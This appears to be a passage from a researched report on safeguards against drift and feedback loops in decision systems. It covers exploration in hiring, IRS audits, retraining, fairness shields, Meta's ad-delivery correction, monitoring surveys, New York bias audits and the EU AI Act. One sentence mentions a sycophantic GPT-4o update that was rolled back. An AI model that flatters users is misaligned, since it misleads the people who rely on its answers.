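The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because nobody used either model on live applications. Li and colleagues reweighted the results of applicants whom recruiters had interviewed, which works only if recruiters did not rely on information missing from the data. This assumption has some support, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones. Li and colleagues also defined "quality" as success in the company's own hiring process, so any bias in its interviews carries over into the results.

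In a further simulation, the researchers made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model soon shifted its interviews towards them. The standard model took much longer, even though the researchers retrained it after every 100 applicants, because it interviewed so few Black applicants that it had little new evidence. When the researchers instead made a minority group less likely to succeed, the exploring model sharply cut that group's interviews. Exploration therefore helps a model learn about drift faster but does not guarantee any group a share of opportunities.

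### Exploration in tax audits

The exploring model selects the applicants with the highest scores, so most applicants are either certain to be selected or certain not to be. Its results therefore cannot give an unbiased estimate for the whole population. Random selection can give one, but it finds fewer problems.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year for research, and audits others because they look risky. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, examined whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each method they tested to select 600 returns a year.

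The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts tax returns into bands by predicted underpayment. It draws more often from the higher bands but picks at random within each band. They know each return's chance of selection, so they can apply inverse-probability weights.

| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found nothing |
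|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted, plus a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Choosing audits partly at random had only small drawbacks. Adaptive bin sampling, which does this, found about 5% less tax than auditing only the cases with the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. It also led to about seven more fruitless audits per 600.

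Adaptive bin sampling is right on average, but the table also shows that a single estimate typically misses by about 31%, compared with about 19% for the method that picks only the highest predictions. Henderson and colleagues argue that public bodies need estimates without systematic bias, and the random errors do average out over many years. An agency that has to detect a change within one year might do better with the third method, whose typical error is about 10%.

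### The burden on innocent people

Critics object that random audits burden taxpayers who have done nothing wrong. The reply is that an agency can keep this burden small, knows its size in advance and spreads it equally, whereas a feedback loop can place a large, unmeasured burden on one group.

Suppose that in the second year of the welfare example the agency had also investigated 200 randomly chosen steady earners. It would have expected to find two frauds at the old fraud rate of 1%, and eight at the new rate of 4%. If it treated six or more as an alarm, it would have had about a 2% chance of a false alarm and about an 80% chance of detecting the change. Each steady earner would have had a one in 80 chance of selection. The agency would have investigated about 192 honest people through these checks, compared with the 3,920 honest irregular earners the tool sent to investigators that year.

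This reply fails when the burden of a random check is not small. The Dutch benefits department, for example, stopped payments during checks, sometimes for months. The burden is also greater if the rules punish a minor mistake with a large repayment, because a random check then exposes an unlucky family to a penalty that others with the same mistake escape. Even the IRS's research audits are heavier than its ordinary ones, since they go through a return almost line by line. An agency can reduce the burden by continuing to pay during random checks and by using documents it already holds.

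Selection can also burden some people more than others, even when everyone has an equal chance of being selected. A person with a permanent job can send in one payslip, while a person with five employers may need weeks to collect the same evidence.

Using the hiring model's bonus for unusual applicants in fraud detection would make matters worse. In hiring, the bonus helps people the company had overlooked get interviews, but in fraud detection it would send investigators to people because they belong to a small or unfamiliar group. Exploration should therefore select people at random when the decision imposes a burden on them. In lending, even random selection can hurt the people chosen, since a borrower who defaults ends up with a lower credit score than before.

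### Updating a model

An organisation can retrain a model on a schedule or whenever a monitor detects drift. It can also recalibrate the model, which adjusts the predicted risks but usually keeps people in the same order of risk. Recalibration would not have helped the welfare agency in its second year, because by then steady earners committed fraud more often than irregular earners and the model ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

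In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) compared policies for updating a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. Their monitor used the kernel two-sample test to compare the model's outputs over the latest 14 days with its earlier outputs, so it did not need data on patients' outcomes.

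Updating after a drift alarm worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best version used the previous 60 days of data. Longer training made the model overfit the new data and lose what it had learned before.

The drift-triggered policy also did better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic, which is more credible than the reported size of the gain. A gain of 0.44 in AUC is hard to believe because, even if the updated model had been perfect, the unchanged one would have scored only 0.56, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers also appear to have tuned the policy on the same months in which they tested it, which tends to exaggerate the performance of the best policy.

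Their comparison of policies measured overall performance, so it does not show whether updates narrowed or widened gaps between groups of patients. There is reason to check, because in another of their experiments the model became steadily less accurate at academic hospitals as they trained it on more data from community hospitals. Similarly, in the study of surgical models, recalibration chosen for a mostly male population fitted men better than women.

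Even on a fixed schedule, retraining on recent data helps only if the near future resembles the recent past. In Cook County's 2023 reassessment, for example, the new property values followed a price boom that had just stalled.

### When retraining feeds a loop

The Toronto simulation could not include feedback because no doctor acted on the predictions. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of continual updating, and in Adam and colleagues' simulations, feedback reversed the benefit of yearly retraining.

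The earlier example of 100 patients with a 40% risk of complications shows how an update can remove a benefit. Treatment has halved the number of complications, so the monitor signals drift and the hospital retrains the model on these results. The new model gives similar patients a risk of 20%. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, these patients go untreated and 40 have complications. The monitor signals drift again, and retraining brings the predicted risk back to 40%. The hospital then alternates between years with 20 complications and years with 40, although neither the patients nor the disease has changed. A more sensitive monitor would only make the hospital switch sooner.

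Retraining corrects drift if the new outcomes come from a representative sample and the model's decisions have not altered them. It reinforces a feedback loop if the organisation knows outcomes only for the cases the model selected, if the model's decisions changed those outcomes, or if the score influenced the officials who recorded them. After a drift alarm, the organisation should therefore investigate the cause and retrain only if the data are suitable. The hospital in the example would first have to correct for the effect of treatment, as Ansari and colleagues propose.

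### Comparison with the old model and rollback

Before an update goes live, an organisation can run the old and new versions on the same cases. If it uses only cases the old version selected, it learns nothing about people whom only the new version would select. A random sample avoids this problem. The organisation should compare results for each group as well as overall.

If an update causes harm, the organisation can roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Rollback works well when the update is the problem, but it does not help when the world has changed, because the old version is also out of date. It also does not remove the records that the faulty version created. If a benefits agency restores an old tool but keeps the wrongful investigations on file, those records can still raise people's scores or enter the data for the next round of training.

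Sometimes the only safe choice is to switch a system off. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review of AI for lung sounds, mentions a widely used sepsis alert that had to be deactivated during the pandemic because it could not adapt to changes in patients. Switching a system off protects people only if the process that replaces it is better. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, applicants went back to caseworkers whose selections the city had also found to be biased. An organisation should therefore measure how well its fallback process works before it has to rely on it.

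### Correcting decisions as they happen

A developer can also change a model's decisions without changing the model, commonly by setting a different cut-off score for each group. Narla tried this method on eight evaluations, including credit, criminal justice and education. It reduced the gap in positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been under 5 points. All five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either ignored very small groups or set the cut-offs on separate data, which suggests that the method was partly correcting noise.

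Fixed cut-offs can go out of date when the population changes. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a program, called a shield, that monitors every decision and changes the model's recommendation when necessary. The shield receives each person's group, the model's recommendation and a numerical penalty for changing it. It must ensure that the gap between groups is within a limit after a set number of decisions, while keeping the expected total penalty as low as possible.

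Suppose a company will make ten hiring decisions, and the acceptance rates for men and women may differ by at most 20 percentage points. After nine decisions, it has accepted three of five men and one of four women. If the tenth applicant is a woman, accepting her brings the rates to 60% and 40%, which is just within the limit. If the tenth applicant is a man, the gap will be at least 25 points whether or not the company accepts him. The shield must therefore act earlier to prevent this.

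The shield works backwards from the last decision. It assigns a cost of zero to any final result within the limit and an infinite cost to any result outside it. At each earlier step, it compares the expected future cost of following the model with that of overruling it, and chooses the option with the lower cost. The calculation is fast because it needs only running totals for each group.

In simulations with four standard datasets, models without a shield broke the limit on acceptance rates in 44% of cases. They broke the limit for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people only, in 65% of cases. Models with a shield never broke either limit. With a limit of 10 points, the shield for acceptance rates usually reduced accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, and by at most about 9. The shield for equal opportunity reduced accuracy by between about 2 and 60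 points.

Even if a shield keeps the gap in acceptance rates within the limit in each period, the gap over all the periods together can exceed it. Suppose a company rejects all of its 49 male applicants and its one female applicant in one quarter, then accepts its one male applicant and all 49 women in the next. The gap is zero in each quarter, but over the half-year the company has accepted 2% of men and 98% of women. Cano and colleagues also built a version that takes earlier periods into account, and it stayed within the limit in every simulated run.

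The guarantee on acceptance rates does not depend on an accurate forecast of who will apply, so it can hold under drift. A wrong forecast only makes the shield overrule the model more often than necessary. But in the tests, decisions did not affect later applicants, so the results provide no evidence about feedback. The equal opportunity version also needs the true outcome for everyone after each decision, which is unavailable in most benefits and lending systems because of selective labels.

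A shield directly harms some individuals, because it changes people's results based on their group and the order in which they applied. This may itself be unlawful. A shield can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. In the welfare example, it could meet its limit by sending thousands of additional honest men to investigators.

### Meta's correction of housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of housing discrimination, partly because its algorithms used protected characteristics to help decide which Facebook users saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty, and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

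The VRS compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of an advertisement's impressions (the times it appears on a screen), the variance is 10%, the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The 50% and 60% are both shares of impressions, not of people.

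Meta sells each impression by auction. An advertisement's value in the auction is the bid multiplied by the chance that the user responds, plus a quality score. While a housing advertisement runs, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bids for different users to reduce it. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes. Because the VRS responds to the variance itself, it can correct drift without identifying the cause.

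The settlement sets targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, Meta met every target in both periods below.

| Limit on variance | First period: target | First period: result | Sept–Dec 2023: target | Sept–Dec 2023: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
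| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

The figures for late 2023 come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed as outside reviewer and the Justice Department accepted. The firm recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and found no difference. Its questions also led Meta to discover that many of the samples used to measure eligible audiences were smaller than intended. Guidehouse estimated that the effect was too small to change the outcome.

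The reviewer could not verify Meta's totals and received no data on costs. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore bought their own advertisements. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the housing label that activates the VRS on only one advertisement in each pair. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they advertised things other than housing, such as golf and hair products.

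In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance exceeded 10% without the VRS and fell below 10% with it. But the researchers did not know the true eligible audience and estimated it from the average results of the advertisements that used the VRS, so those advertisements may look closer to the target than they were.

Alongside this improvement, each advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the VRS on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements, but in a smaller test it barely changed who saw them.

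Imana and colleagues also identify gaps in the targets. An advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as having no variance by sex. The targets also give every advertisement equal weight and allow up to 19% of the larger ones to exceed the 10% limit for race. If those were the biggest campaigns, they could account for about 79% of all impressions, judging by the sizes of political advertisements on Meta. The settlement allows this, but Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did it.

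The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024. The published results therefore leave out roughly the last year and a half of oversight.

### Human review and appeal

A reviewer can correct a system only if they judge some cases better than it does and keep to that judgement after seeing its output. The evidence on whether reviewers do either is mixed, and little of it concerns drift directly.

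The recruiters in Li and colleagues' study did not see any model's scores, so their choices were independent. Yet among interviewed applicants on whom the recruiters and the standard model would have disagreed, the company hired 17–20% of those the model favoured and 5–8% of those the recruiters favoured. The researchers cite another study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a CV. People who work at that speed are unlikely to correct a model reliably.

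Other reviewers do resist a system's advice. Clinicians in Toronto, for example, disagreed with about a third of CHARTwatch's alerts, although they may have been wrong to. But Glickman and Sharot's experiment suggests that even reviewers who reject some of a system's advice may gradually adopt its bias.

An agency can measure how much a tool's flags influence its officials. It could take 400 flagged cases, show officials the flag in half of them, and mix the other half into their ordinary work with the flag hidden. If officials find fraud in 30% of the cases with a visible flag and 15% of the cases with a hidden one, seeing the flag accounts for half of the fraud findings in the first group.

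Even independent reviewers can easily miss drift, because each sees only a few cases. In the second year of the welfare example, the share of investigations that find fraud falls from 10% to 2%. An official with 20 cases a month would find about two frauds a month before the change and usually none or one afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance. If the agency added up all the decisions, it would see the change at once. The Department for Work and Pensions did this when it compared its model's referrals by age.

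Review also covers only the cases that reach a reviewer. If a company's recruiters read only a model's shortlist, the company will not learn about good applicants the model left out.

Appeals can reveal errors that reviewers missed, but only if people know about the decision and have the means to challenge it. The people who appeal may also be unrepresentative, as the owners of expensive homes in Cook County were. Suppose an assessor overvalues 1,000 cheap homes and 200 expensive ones. If 2% of the cheap homes' owners appeal and 20% of the expensive homes' owners do, the assessor receives 20 appeals about cheap homes and 40 about expensive ones, and may conclude that the problem lies with expensive homes. An organisation should therefore compare appeals with a random check of unchallenged decisions. It should also correct its training data after a successful appeal so that the next model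 doesn't learn from the mistake.

### Which safeguard limits which harm

No single safeguard covers both drift and feedback, and several depend on random checks for their data.

| Safeguard | Harm it can limit | Harm it cannot limit | Main cost to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Errors hidden by selective labels, including concept drift among people the system passes over | Errors in how officials record outcomes | Checks on people under no suspicion |
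| Exploration of uncertain cases | Exclusion of people unlike those in past records | Bias in the outcome the model learns from | Extra scrutiny of small groups if the decision is a burden |
| Retraining and recalibration | Errors from drift, if the new outcomes are representative | Feedback loops that distort the new outcomes | New errors for groups with few cases |
| Comparison and rollback | Harm from a faulty update | Drift in the world and harm already done | Delay to updates that would help people |
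| Fairness shield | Gaps between groups in decision rates, including gaps caused by drift | Wrong choices within a group | Individual results that depend on group membership |
| Control of advertisement delivery (VRS) | Unequal exposure to housing advertisements | A fall in the number of people who see them | Estimates of users' race and fewer people reached |
| Human review | Individual errors that a reviewer can recognise | Errors in cases that no reviewer sees, and biases that reviewers share | Delay, and intrusion into private records |
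| Appeal | Wrong decisions that people know about and can challenge | Harm to people who do not know or cannot appeal | Effort and stress for the person harmed |

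## Surveys and audits of monitoring practice

Most safeguards against drift and feedback work only if an organisation monitors how its system treats people. Few organisations publish such monitoring, so researchers have asked practitioners about it, examined the available tools and searched for audits that employers must publish by law.

### Workshops at the US standards institute

In April and May 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' statements with a review of 87 papers and sorts both into six categories of monitoring. The last column below applies the categories to the invented welfare tool.

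| Category | What an organisation monitors | Possible problem with the welfare tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Fraud estimates become wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Earnings data arrive late or incomplete |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Officials adopt the tool's bias |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Fraudsters use steady payslips to avoid a flag |
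| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | The agency can no longer justify its investigations |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Honest women stop applying |

The gap between men and women that widened in the tool's first year could fall into more than one category. Staff who monitored only functionality would have found no fault, because the tool's estimates were still correct. Rao and colleagues discuss unequal harm to groups under the category of large-scale impacts, but it can also be a compliance issue. An agency that assigns each category to a different team would have to decide which team compares groups.

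Participants named drift detection as a barrier, but many of their questions were about what a monitor needs before it can run. One asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline. Others wanted thresholds for deciding when a deviation requires action, or said they lacked good data on true outcomes. These correspond to the reference window, the alarm threshold and the known outcomes that statistical tests require, so a better test will not help an organisation that has none of them.

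Rao and colleagues also list insufficient research on human–AI feedback loops as a gap, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary released in March 2026, includes it among the highlights. The term is broader here than in research on policing or lending, and covers, for example, collecting users' opinions and using post-release results to improve pre-release tests. One participant asked how teams could use the latest customer feedback to fine-tune a model. That practice can create a harmful loop, as it did in Williams and colleagues' chatbot simulation. The workshops are evidence that practitioners worry about feedback, but not of how many systems learn from data that their own decisions have distorted.

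It also remained unclear who should monitor a system and who should act on the results, partly because no single organisation has all the information. A provider knows how it trained a model but may not know how customers use it, while a deployer sees the cases but often cannot inspect the model. Privacy law and commitments to customers may prevent them from sharing records. Outside evaluations could help, but participants said that these are often done only once.

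Participants also asked how often to monitor, and whether to do it on a schedule or in response to particular events. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Staff can run sequential tests after every case, which partly answers the question. But an agency that learns the outcomes of few cases will still detect a change late, however often it checks.

These findings are participants' opinions, and nobody tested how well their monitoring worked. Two of the workshops were open only to invited experts. In the third, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though some chose more than one role. The work also focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots, so it is weaker evidence about tools that score people for benefits or loans. People who attend a workshop on monitoring are probably more interested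 in it than most, which suggests that other organisations have made less progress. However, some may have attended because they were having unusual difficulty with monitoring.

### What incident reports leave out

An organisation may rely on reports of individual incidents instead of regular measurements. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. People may also not know they can report a problem, or may find reporting too much work.

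Even a good reporting system can miss a harm that is spread thinly over thousands of people. A doctor can report that a model missed one patient's sepsis, but no doctor could have noticed from individual patients the rise in false positives that Kolla and colleagues measured in the veterans' risk model. Reports of adverse events with medical AI are therefore better suited to detecting sudden, visible failures than drift, and a low number of reports is not evidence that a system treats groups equally.

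### What monitoring tools check by default

Narla points out that AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used fairness toolkits, evaluate a model at a single point in time. Staff can run the toolkits again on new data, but must arrange this themselves. Narla also cites a 2017 checklist by Breck and colleagues for judging whether a machine learning system is ready for use. None of the checklist's seven monitoring tests covers fairness.

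Some commercial services do more. Amazon SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on live data on a schedule and sends an alert when the confidence interval for a measure falls outside an allowed range. The user has to choose that range and collect enough data. Suppose an agency allows a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' flag rates, and the true rates are 30% and 18%, a gap of 12 points. With 500 people from each group a month, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either side of the measured gap. The whole interval will lie above the limit, triggering an alert, in only about one month in nine. Staff who see one alert followed by several quiet months may dismiss the alert as noise.

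Narla describes these tools in a review of earlier work and does not survey how organisations use them. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure which tools were available. One asked whether any third-party monitoring tools existed and whether anyone had assessed them.

Leest and colleagues summarise interviews and case studies which suggest that many monitoring rules come from engineers' individual judgement. An engineer might set an alert that triggers if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and explain the rule only in a chat message or personal notes. Other teams cannot easily reuse such a rule or judge whether it still makes sense. Practitioners also reported alert fatigue, partly because standard tests raised too many alarms, as statistical theory predicts for large systems.

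Such rules compare groups only if someone adds a comparison, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' interviews with providers and deployers suggest that few people do. All these studies rely on self-reports. Organisations have more reason to overstate the quality of their monitoring than to understate it, so an admission that monitoring is improvised is more credible than a claim that it is thorough.

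### Bias audits in New York

Researchers can study practice under New York City's Local Law 144 without interviews, because employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish a yearly bias audit and give applicants notice. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

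An employer that has not published an audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish would be 10% if the law covered 140 of these employers, but 70% if it covered only 20. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

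The published results are probably better than the unpublished ones. The audits report an impact ratio, which is normally a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

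*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger collection of 116 audits found by November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is less favourable but consistent with the earlier one, because each audit contains many ratios. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and these are spread at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will include a low one.

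### Why the audits seldom reveal drift

Published yearly audits can rarely be compared over time, so they seldom reveal slow changes. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not determine when the employer had started using the tool. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a change in the results came from a new model or from different applicants.

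The choice of data can hide drift as well. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports, so they could not show any later change. Others combined new data with old. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men in both years, but its selection rate for women falls from 45% to 35%, so the impact ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.7. An auditor who pools equal numbers of applicants from the two years will calculate a rate of 40% for women and a ratio of 0.8, which does not count as a warning sign.

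The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that contains little or no information about itself. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real use. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people.

Missing data on race or sex affected 83% of the audits. Suppose an audited tool selected 90 of 200 women and 50% of men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The ratio could be as low as 0.72 if they are all rejected women, or as high as 1.12 if they are all selected women. A real fall from 0.9 to 0.8 the next year would be smaller than this range.

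Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges wherever an audit stated how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to a single group. If these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 would fall to 28%.

### Official audits of the city

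In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found that its reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate. Even if the city handled them well, complaints would be a poor way to detect drift, because applicants may not know that an employer used an AI tool.

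The city's oversight of its own AI is also incomplete. Smart Cities Dive reports that in August 2026 the Comptroller found the city had only partly carried out three recommendations from a 2023 audit and had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. The city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list may mean better reporting, wider use of AI or both, but it does not show that anyone monitors the tools.

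### How far practice lags behind research

This evidence cannot show what share of organisations monitor for drift or unequal treatment, because workshop participants volunteered, interviewees described their own work and employers chose what to publish. It does establish that the main obstacle is often a lack of baselines and outcome data rather than the choice of statistical test. Researchers have tests that can detect a large gap between groups from a few hundred known outcomes, but many practitioners don't have the data to run them.

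A regulator could estimate how common monitoring is by choosing deployers at random and requiring each to produce its latest comparison of groups. If 30 of 100 could, the true share would probably be between 22% and 40%.

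## What laws and published standards require

Most duties under the EU AI Act concern the design and testing of a system before release, but several articles apply to harms that develop later. None uses the word "drift", so how far they protect people depends on how courts and regulators interpret them.

### Does the feedback clause cover retraining?

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence a system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

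The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not define "continue to learn". The best guidance is in its recitals, introductory paragraphs that are not binding but help courts interpret the law. Recital 128 describes learning after release as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and Recital 12 links adaptiveness to self-learning that lets a system change during use. A credit model that adjusts itself after every repayment clearly fits these descriptions.

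The welfare tool is a harder case. At month 24, the agency's staff collected the recent investigations, trained a new version and installed it. A provider could argue that the tool does not "continue to learn" because nothing adapted automatically. The same phrase appears in the Act's rules on changes to a system, and courts usually give a phrase the same meaning throughout a law.

On the other hand, Article 15(4) does not contain the word "automatically", and Recital 128 concerns a different duty. The harm is also the same whether a program or an employee starts the retraining. If only automatic learning counted, a provider could avoid the clause by having an employee start each retraining.

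The clause therefore probably covers a program that retrains a model and installs new versions automatically. Whether it covers retraining by staff is less clear, because the recitals favor the narrow reading while the clause's purpose favors the wide one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification* of high-risk AI (2026) do not resolve this, because they cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

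A frozen model learns nothing after release, so the clause does not cover it, even though sampling, individual and feature loops can still occur.

| How the system changes | Does the feedback clause apply? | Other duties that may help |
|---|---|---|
| It adapts itself during use | Yes | Data governance, monitoring, limits on unplanned changes |
| A program retrains it and installs new versions | Probably | The same |
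| Staff retrain it from time to time | Uncertain | The same |
| Nobody changes it | No | Data governance before release, general robustness, monitoring |

### Duties that do not depend on learning

Article 10(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Providers must also take measures against those biases and identify gaps in the data. The recital on this duty, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, uses the term "feedback loops". Neither text limits the duty to systems that continue to learn.

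This duty fits the retraining at month 24 well. The agency used the tool on steady earners, but the new training data contained none. Article 10 also requires data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Retraining on those records alone would probably breach Article 10, whatever "continue to learn" means.

Article 10 is weaker for frozen models because it concerns data sets, which a provider examines before release. The provider could notice then that a past investigation raises a person's score, but it could not see in the data that honest women will stop applying once investigations begin.

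Article 15 also contains general duties that apply to frozen models. A high-risk system must perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, particularly those from its interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that feedback loops can cause the shifts in data that robustness researchers study, which supports applying the general duties to loops around frozen models. But lawmakers wrote a separate sentence for systems that keep learning, and it would add little if the general duties already covered every loop.

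The general duties would catch concept drift more easily than fairness drift. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. By month 18, the share of the welfare tool's flags that lead to a finding of fraud has fallen from 10% to 2%, so its accuracy is no longer consistent. At month 12, however, the tool's estimates are still correct, and a provider could argue that it meets Article 15 even though its false positive rate for women has tripled.

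### Planned and unplanned changes

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance. A change that alters the system's intended purpose also counts.

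Drift is a change in the world, not in the system, so it does not trigger a new assessment. Recital 128 gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may require one. In the first year of the welfare example, only the applicants changed, so the system would not need a new assessment.

Article 43(4) also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. How well this protects people depends on the limits the provider sets. Suppose a provider documents that it will retrain the welfare tool monthly and that the tool will flag 5% to 25% of applicants. At month 24 the retrained tool flags 20%, which is within the plan, although three-quarters of the people it flags are women.

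A provider cannot consistently claim that its system continues to learn to get this exemption, then deny it to avoid the feedback clause. But it may not need the exemption, because the definition in Article 3 excludes planned changes from the first kind of substantial modification whether or not the system continues to learn. If "learn" covers only automatic adaptation, a provider that plans its manual retraining could avoid both a new assessment and the feedback clause.

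An agency that retrains a tool it has bought may take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. Since July 2026, the article has also required the original provider to tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and to give it access for testing.

### Who has to monitor, and for what

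Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 3 defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider might therefore monitor only how much fraud the welfare tool finds. But those requirements include the Article 10 duty to look for bias, so there is a good argument that monitoring must also compare results across groups.

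Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. It does not specify a disparity measure, a monitoring frequency, a detection delay or a false alarm rate. Nor does it oblige deployers to supply the data providers need. It also excludes sensitive operational data held by police, which may include the records that would reveal a feedback loop in a tool that predicts reoffending.

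Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), also requires providers to manage risks continuously throughout a system's life and to evaluate new risks that monitoring reveals. Its duty to take measures, however, refers only to the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the provider identified in a separate step. The sensible reading is that a risk becomes known once monitoring reveals it. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it may not cover harm that results mainly from how harshly an agency treats the people a tool flags.

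Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to support monitoring. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for some tests. An agency that learns 20 relevant outcomes a month needs more than a year of data to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 15%. If it deletes the logs after six months and has no other record of the tool's flags, it will never have more than about 120 cases to test, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reaches about 17%.

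Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions do not mention comparisons between groups, an agency may conclude that it does not have to make them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

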